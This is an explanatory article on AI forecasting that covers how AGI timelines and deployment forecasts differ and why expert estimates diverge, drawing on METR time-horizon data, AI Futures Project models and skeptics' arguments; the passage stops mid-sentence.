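# AGI timelines or near-term deployment: what AI forecasts should focus on, and why expert estimates diverge

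## What AI forecasts predict: capability, use at work and AGI

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict, usually with probabilities, how artificial intelligence will develop and what effects it will have. Its best-known subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for AGI, so each forecaster has to choose a threshold, and a predicted date means little unless that threshold is stated. Many forecasts are about other questions, such as how long a programming task an AI system will be able to complete next year, how many firms will pay for such a system, or how wages will change in the occupations it affects.

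People often mix three questions about AI: what the systems will be able to do, how much people and firms will use them, and how that use will affect jobs and output. A capability forecast answers only the first question, while a deployment forecast covers the other two and depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and occupations once it is available. Any prediction about AI and the economy therefore combines a guess about capability with a guess about diffusion, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), and the forecaster may state only the combined result.

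The answers to these questions can be decades apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the US policy research organization RAND, give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both could be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Sarma and colleagues don't assume the same delay for AI, because software spreads over the internet almost immediately (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch) and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout.

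### Customer service, taken through the three questions

Customer service is a useful test case because AI systems already do some of it and several people have made bold predictions about it.

Karger and colleagues, who surveyed economists and other groups about AI's economic effects, described a "rapid" scenario for AI capability in which AI systems by 2030 can surpass all customer service agents, along with paralegals, clerical workers and freelance software engineers. They counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and as reliably as people do it today. A system that resolves most complaints well but occasionally gives customers false information about refunds would not qualify.

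They also told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely it would be adopted, because regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting a new system into an existing business could hold back its use. So a forecaster could be certain that the rapid scenario will happen and still expect most callers in 2030 to reach a person. A forecast of use needs its own measure, such as the share of customer conversations that AI handles from start to finish. That share depends partly on things that tests of the AI don't measure, such as whether the system can access the firm's billing records, who pays when it makes a mistake, and how long the firm's contract with its current call center has left to run.

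Some forecasts are about jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone". Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts this remark with continued growth in the Philippines, one of the main countries to which foreign companies send such work. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding in late 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Worldwide, however, call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight showed a fall from a year earlier.

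These figures are less contradictory than they look. The Philippine number covers information technology and back-office work as well as call centers, and one country can gain jobs while the world loses them. AI might even have contributed to the gain. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune (2026) that labor crosses borders more easily when language does, and an earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Others whom Fortune cites think AI's weaknesses will keep call centers in business. A 5.3% decline is far from "totally gone", and headcount alone isn't enough to determine how much of the decline AI caused or what AI can do. Steady employment, for example, wouldn't prove that AI couldn't answer customers' questions.

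### How to read a timeline

An AGI forecast is a capability forecast about most cognitive work, whereas the example above concerned one occupation. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined AGI threshold. Newspapers tend to report a single year from that distribution, and their choice of year can make AGI seem much nearer or further away.

Here is an invented timeline, as a forecaster might draw it up at the end of 2026.

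| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in each year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 9% | 21% |
| 2030 | 7% | 28% |
| 2031 | 6% | 34% |
| 2032 | 5% | 39% |
| 2033–2034 | 4% | 47% |
| 2035 | 3% | 50% |
| 2036–2045 | 2% | 70% |
| 2046–2065 | 1% | 90% |
| After 2065, or never | (10% in total) | |

The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. In the table, that is the end of 2035. The 10th percentile, the date by which the chance reaches 10%, falls in 2028, about seven years before the median. The 90th percentile is the end of 2065, 30 years after the median. Statisticians call this wider spread on the late side a long right tail. It is common in AGI timelines, partly because AGI can't arrive before the forecast is made but could take any length of time after that.

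The most likely single year, or mode, is 2029, six years before the median. The forecaster gives 2029 a 9% chance, more than any other year, and so considers it the best single guess but 91% likely to be wrong. The median is the year by which the yearly chances add up to 50%. It falls later than the mode because much of the probability is spread over many later years, each with a small chance.

One reason to give AGI a higher chance per year in the late 2020s than in the 2040s is that AI companies probably can't afford to keep increasing the computing power behind their models as quickly as they have been. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, notes that a trillion-dollar computing cluster may be feasible around 2030 but is probably close to the most that the US economy could support. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance per year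 may start to drop. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes AGI forecasts, similarly says that its own estimates spread the remaining probability thinly over many later years because growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers slows.

The median of a skewed timeline can also move back by more years than have passed, even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything. Suppose 2027, 2028 and 2029 go by without AGI, and the forecaster learns nothing else relevant. The 21% probability on those years is gone, and half of the remaining 79% lies before the spring of 2041. That date is the new median, a little over five years later than the old one. A receding median may therefore reflect bad forecasting or just the passage of time, and one has to look at the original distribution to tell which.

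Confusion between mode and median has produced some wrong headlines. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year (the mode) and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, after several newspapers had reported a large delay, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed the mistakes in the coverage. The newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians, or with the output of a new model. In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland had moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers were therefore right that the forecasts had moved later.

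### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Many AI forecasts are conditional, meaning they assume that some other event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving this century, with a median date of 2045 if it does. That forecaster believes there is a 35% chance of AGI by 2045 (half of 70%). People can repeat the 2045 median without the condition and not notice the omission, which makes the forecaster's estimate seem to be 50%.

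A forecast's assumptions can also be political. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has stated its forecasts on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Its members had previously been unclear about this, and some of them had assumed something different from what the published materials implied. Someone who expects heavy regulation could accept all their technical estimates and still expect AGI years later than they do.

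Conditional forecasts have a more constructive use too, which is to find out what people disagree about. Karger and colleagues asked each respondent how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and then asked what the economy would look like in each case. An invented example shows what this buys. Say an economist expects call center employment in some country to fall by 5% if AI progress is slow, 20% if it is moderate and 60% if it is rapid, and gives those cases chances of 50%, 35% and 15%. The average expected fall is

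(0.50 × 5%) + (0.35 × 20%) + (0.15 × 60%) = 18.5%.

A colleague accepts all three conditional figures but is more impressed by recent AI, and gives the cases chances of 20%, 30% and 50%, for a total of 37%. The two disagree only about AI. Somebody else might give the cases the same chances as the economist and still expect hardly any job losses, because they think employers will be slow to let people go however good the software gets. An outsider who saw only the totals couldn't tell these disagreements apart, and more evidence about AI capability would settle only the one between the economist and the colleague.

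Forecasts also differ on what counts as the arrival of a capability. Sarma and colleagues define it as the first time a system with that capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Legal, regulatory or strategic constraints may keep the system there for some time. Other forecasters require some availability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, requires AGI to be commercially available and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Even so, a product that meets this definition would presumably be on sale before half of all accounting firms had reorganized around it.

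### Who makes the forecasts

The leaders of AI companies make the most widely quoted predictions. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "confident" of very powerful AI within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in three to five. They see their companies' models before anyone else does. They also have investors to persuade, so many people discount their predictions, perhaps too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that these leaders had been only a little too optimistic about the preceding 18 months.

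AI researchers are a far larger and more varied group, and surveys have collected answers from thousands of them. They know the technical obstacles first-hand but, as Sarma and colleagues observe, they have no track record on AGI, so nobody can check how well their probabilities match events. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when it will show up in growth or employment. The economists whom Karger and colleagues recruited had published on AI, spoken at conferences on AI and the economy, or held posts in leading economics departments. They are more used to thinking about why firms adopt new technology slowly than to judging what an AI laboratory will achieve next year.

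Superforecasters are people with a verified record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions. Groups of these skilled generalists can match or beat specialists on well-specified questions about the near future. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event several decades away.

Modeling groups, such as the AI Futures Project, forecast with explicit calculations. They might estimate how quickly uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer's work) is growing, then calculate when it will reach the level a milestone requires. They then adjust the result by hand for whatever the model leaves out. When an earlier version of the group's model gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder, Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the model had errors he hadn't found. Critics can see which of a model's assumptions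 to dispute, though the model still rests on a good deal of judgment.

The labels overlap in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). These "experts" include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so their median forecast doesn't reflect the views of AI researchers alone.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. That spring, the median LEAP expert had forecast AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI was defined as a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the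 useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Some of that gap must come from the different milestones, and some from the conditions attached. How much remains after accounting for both, and what explains it? People who have to plan a career, a training budget or a law before the experts agree also need to know whether forecasts of AI at work over the next few years have to wait for an answer about AGI.

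## The case that AGI is a few years away

Most people who expect AGI within a few years argue from trends and don't think it requires a new invention. AI companies already have several methods that still make models more capable, and models have improved faster since 2024 than before. If that continues, they expect AI to first take over the programming at AI companies, perhaps as early as 2027, and then speed up the rest of the research needed for AGI. The argument depends heavily on this last step, because the best measurements cover little besides software work.

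### Where the progress comes from

There are four main ways to make an AI system more capable. The first is pretraining, in which a company trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Larger networks with more data tend to do better. The second is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. The third is to let the model use more computation when it answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, do this by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The fourth is better agent software, the program around a model that lets it run code, open files and try again after a mistake.

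Progress can continue even if one of these methods starts to yield less. For example, a company that gains less from larger pretraining runs can put more of its computing power into reinforcement learning.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one way to check whether these methods are still improving AI models. Individual tests stop measuring progress once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines results from many tests on a single scale. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

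The timing alone doesn't prove causation, but a second comparison by Epoch AI also supports it. Since September 2024 the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. This suggests that the older methods still bring progress and that the newer ones have more than doubled its pace. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored about 137 in September 2024. Adding 14 points a year gives 167 in November 2026, so the record of 174 is about half a year ahead of that trend.

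The index alone isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what score AGI would get. It also combines uneven abilities into one average. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166 points, it scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

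### METR's time horizon

Forecasters who want a more concrete unit use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates a time horizon. METR collects self-contained, computer-checkable tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals averaging about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The curve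 slopes downward because longer tasks are usually harder. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a system may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and a programmer who knew the code well might need much less time.

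The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the start date. The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks. The last column converts each doubling time into yearly growth.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

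The fastest of these rates has fallen a little at most, though a forecaster might reasonably have expected a larger drop because it rests on the fewest models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of being below about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

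A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. If that continued, the horizon would reach ten working weeks in late 2027 and about two working years in late 2028. This extrapolation is probably the simplest argument for short timelines.

### How far to trust the trend

Long horizons are hard to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model solved nearly every task in the test. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it estimated at eight hours or more. In May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks but did not solve the problem.

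Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift forecast dates by only about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

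*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of machine learning tasks, estimates that time horizons double every 4.8 months. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Here too, the estimates are fairly consistent on the rate of growth but not on the length of the horizon.

A subtler problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, with a time horizon under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, at about an hour, so some of the apparent speed of progress in 2024 was an artifact. This does little to weaken the case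 for short timelines, because the growth from one hour to one week came after the easy stretch.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an analysis of the January data, predicted that *METR Time Horizons* growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of companies' computing power. It had started with a small share, so companies could at first increase it much faster than their total computing power. As of November 2026, the slowdown hadn't appeared. Longer reasoning also doesn't account for all the progress. GPT-6 Astra probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

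The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble most jobs. METR itself says they are "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its November update included some tasks that require judgment, and models did poorly on them. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

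Real work inside AI companies shows a gap as well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data and the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A believer in short timelines can reasonably reply that a constant gap only means a delay. A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, so at the current pace real work would follow the benchmark by about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. Four months is too short to show whether the gap will keep widening. If it does, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do a programmer's job.

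### Turning a trend into a date

The AI Futures Project makes the most detailed attempt to predict dates from such trends. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones require AI to do the rest of the research too, including choosing what to try next, which the group calls "research taste".

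The group's model projects the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The projection includes the extra growth from AI that helps with the research. It is harder to decide how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. The group first estimated this using METR's time horizon. Each forecaster chose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would have, and the model calculated when AI would reach it.

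In the spring, this method led the group to much earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's new data. He had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

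That second change shows the method's main weakness. There is no agreed time horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. They also admit that people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

An invented example shows how much the shape of the trend matters. Suppose the 80% horizon is now 8 hours, the next doubling will take four months, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,048 hours, roughly a working year. If all eight doublings take four months each, AI reaches that horizon in 32 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 23 months, and if each takes 10% more, 46 months. In the accelerating case, any number of doublings fits within 40 months, so raising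 the requirement from one working year to a thousand adds about 11 months.

Past data don't settle which curve is right. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date). But an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens, looks just like an exponential early on, and METR points out that small differences in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

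### A model with three inputs

Partly for these reasons, the group now gives most weight to coding uplift at AI companies instead. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes as a first approximation that this quantity grows exponentially.

Lifland and colleagues offer a simple version of the model with three inputs, and give Kokotajlo's median estimates for August 2026:

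- Present uplift is 2x.
- The doubling time of (uplift − 1) is 5 months.
- The Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20x.

Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. Since 2 to the power of 4.25 is about 19, this takes 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months, and 21 months from August 2026 is May 2028. In general,

months needed = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)].

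The first row of the table below is Kokotajlo's estimate, and the other rows show how the date changes with different inputs.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift required | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.2x | 8 months | 20x | 53 | January 2031 |
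| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |

Slower doubling alone delays the date by 13 months, and a present uplift of 1.2x alone delays it by a year. Together they delay it by more than two and a half years. Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x, the median value in the group's full model, delays it by only about four months. This low sensitivity to the requirement is an advantage over the time-horizon method, where nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of ten.

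Present uplift is itself uncertain, and all the values in the table have some support. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, put their own uplift at 4x on average. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgment between the two.

The doubling time comes from similar surveys, in which Anthropic's employees reported that uplift had grown from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, this means (uplift − 1) doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues corrected this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The employees probably overestimate how much AI helps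 them, but this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration grew over time.

The group's third method uses revenue. The annualized revenue of the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

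In August 2026 the three forecasters, after adjusting the full model's results by hand, gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
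| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is half a year earlier than the simple calculation gives with his inputs, partly because uplift in the full model grows faster as AI gets closer to being able to do every coding task. Lifland again moved his date later to allow for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

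In the last column, three people who share a model and largely the same evidence differ by 40 years on when the Automated Coder is 90% likely to exist. They are much closer on the early dates. All three thought there was at least a 10% chance that it would exist by the middle of 2027, so someone who finds Lifland's caution persuasive still has to take seriously the possibility that it arrives in the next few years.

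### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the group moved its forecasts earlier again, mainly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. From this estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. The speedup also came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario, which one of its co-authors had called roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

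In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group's new forecast of 2027 drew on several ways of extrapolating:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in coding uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
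| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The first method runs the model many times with different inputs and discards the runs that don't fit the new evidence. It gives a later date if the remaining runs must also match a smaller effect, 1.2x, in May 2026. The method is reasonable in principle, but here it relies on the small fraction of runs that happened to fit, from a model whose predictions had just proved far off. Lifland and colleagues describe their search for what went wrong as highly preliminary. The other methods provide little independent confirmation, since nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate for Anthropic.

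Others reached similar conclusions from the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

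The boldest forecast in the November update is about AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work. The group's members gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. This threshold is higher than AGI, so by their estimates AGI before 2028 must be at least as likely.

Research taste is the weakest part of the argument from the coding data to this forecast. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites in the August update, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks whose answers can be checked. The evaluations that METR's staff found useless were tasks without checkable answers. The 2027 dates are plausible if ability on checkable research problems carries over to vaguer ones. Otherwise, AI could write all of a company's code and people would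 still have to decide what the code should be for.

### What AI companies expect

The 2025 predictions by Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis both fall between 2027 and 2030. Cotra reports that Anthropic has since written, in the filing for its public share offering, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, though it gave no date for AGI. To meet the threshold, AI capabilities must be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI is automating that research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

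The forecasts of less prominent employees are also some evidence. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that some company researchers they respect were predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI research would be automated sooner than they themselves expected. They gave this only a little weight, since many other researchers have longer timelines. Still, if nobody at the companies believed an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

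## The case that AGI is a decade or more away

People who expect AGI in the 2040s or later mostly agree that AI has improved quickly, but they doubt that the improvement will extend to abilities that programming and mathematics tests barely measure, or that it will last once AI companies can no longer multiply their spending every year. Results from 2026 have refuted some of their older arguments. Slow adoption by firms would delay the effects of AGI but not AGI itself.

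### Abilities that AI systems lack

A new employee usually does better after a manager corrects a mistake, but an AI model usually doesn't. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed after release. During a task the model can use the text available to it, and agent software can save notes for later. But notes can only record what someone has put into words, and a person who has worked in an office for six months knows a good deal that nobody there wrote down.

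Long projects make this worse. Over several weeks, a worker has to remember why the team made an early decision, notice when the plan has stopped making sense, and sometimes start again. A system that can't do this may complete every step competently and still deliver the wrong result.

Several prominent researchers argued in 2025 that such weaknesses come from the current approach itself. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said that language models imitate what people write and can't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist of Meta, has long argued that predicting text won't teach a system enough about the physical world to plan in it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models generalize far worse than people do, and guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. In one survey,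 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

Someone can doubt that current methods are enough and still expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis has named continual learning and long-term planning as missing pieces, yet he expects AGI within a few years. Sutskever's range starts in 2030. Concluding that AGI is decades away also requires believing that nobody will find the missing pieces soon, and there is very little evidence about how long finding them will take.

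Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, accepts the missing-abilities argument but still has a short timeline because he expects AI to improve AI. After he predicted superintelligence by 2030, a reader who uses AI at work every day objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) largely agreed with the reader about the present. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they learn poorly, and he thinks the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong".

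Daniel Kokotajlo makes the same reply in more detail. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought him together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher with longer timelines. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He argued that progress would then speed up and limitations such as data inefficiency (AI's need for far more examples than a person) would "melt away relatively quickly", resulting in AI that learns flexibly from all sorts of experience.

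AI may not be able to gain the abilities it lacks by automating AI research, because the research may require those abilities. Human researchers pursue projects for months, learn from failed experiments and develop a sense of which ideas are worth trying. Systems without these abilities could automate the research only if companies can divide it into short pieces whose results are easy to check. Performance on research tasks is therefore some of the best evidence on whether AI can automate the research without them, and models still do badly on some of those tasks.

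### Objections that results have overtaken

Skeptics used to have good evidence that AI couldn't cope with the unfamiliar. Much of it came from the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 with colored-grid puzzles that people find easy. Each puzzle follows its own rule, so memorized knowledge helps little. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and they score higher if they use fewer moves. People could solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1%.

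Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the model of that name. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified a score of 100% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 95.8%.

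Skeptics can fairly complain about the 30-point difference between the two setups, because the people who took the test needed no special equipment. But a company can sell the equipment with the model. Even a score of 70% is high enough to refute the old objection and show that systems built on language models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by exploring it.

A second objection was that AI loses track of what it is doing in long tasks with many dependent decisions. Epoch AI tests this with Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. The model has to play without help by clicking on a screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%.

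The game is almost ten years old, so the models' training data probably included a lot about it. Epoch AI's researchers therefore also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% at the original's, although the sequel's is easier. So prior knowledge can't explain all of the models' success. Top human players still do far better, winning an estimated 85% of games in the original and about 95% in the sequel.

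Skeptics once cited mathematics as a third weakness of language models, which they thought could only recombine what they had read. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. A supposed inability to reason therefore no longer justifies a long timeline.

These defeats all came on tasks that a computer can score. Once an ability can be scored automatically, companies can train models on similar problems until they do well. Believers in short timelines take this as a sign that models will overcome any remaining weakness once someone builds a test for it. Skeptics answer that a good score shows only that a model can pass that test, perhaps by a method that doesn't help with other tasks. One way to judge between these views is to give AI work that nobody designed as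 a test.

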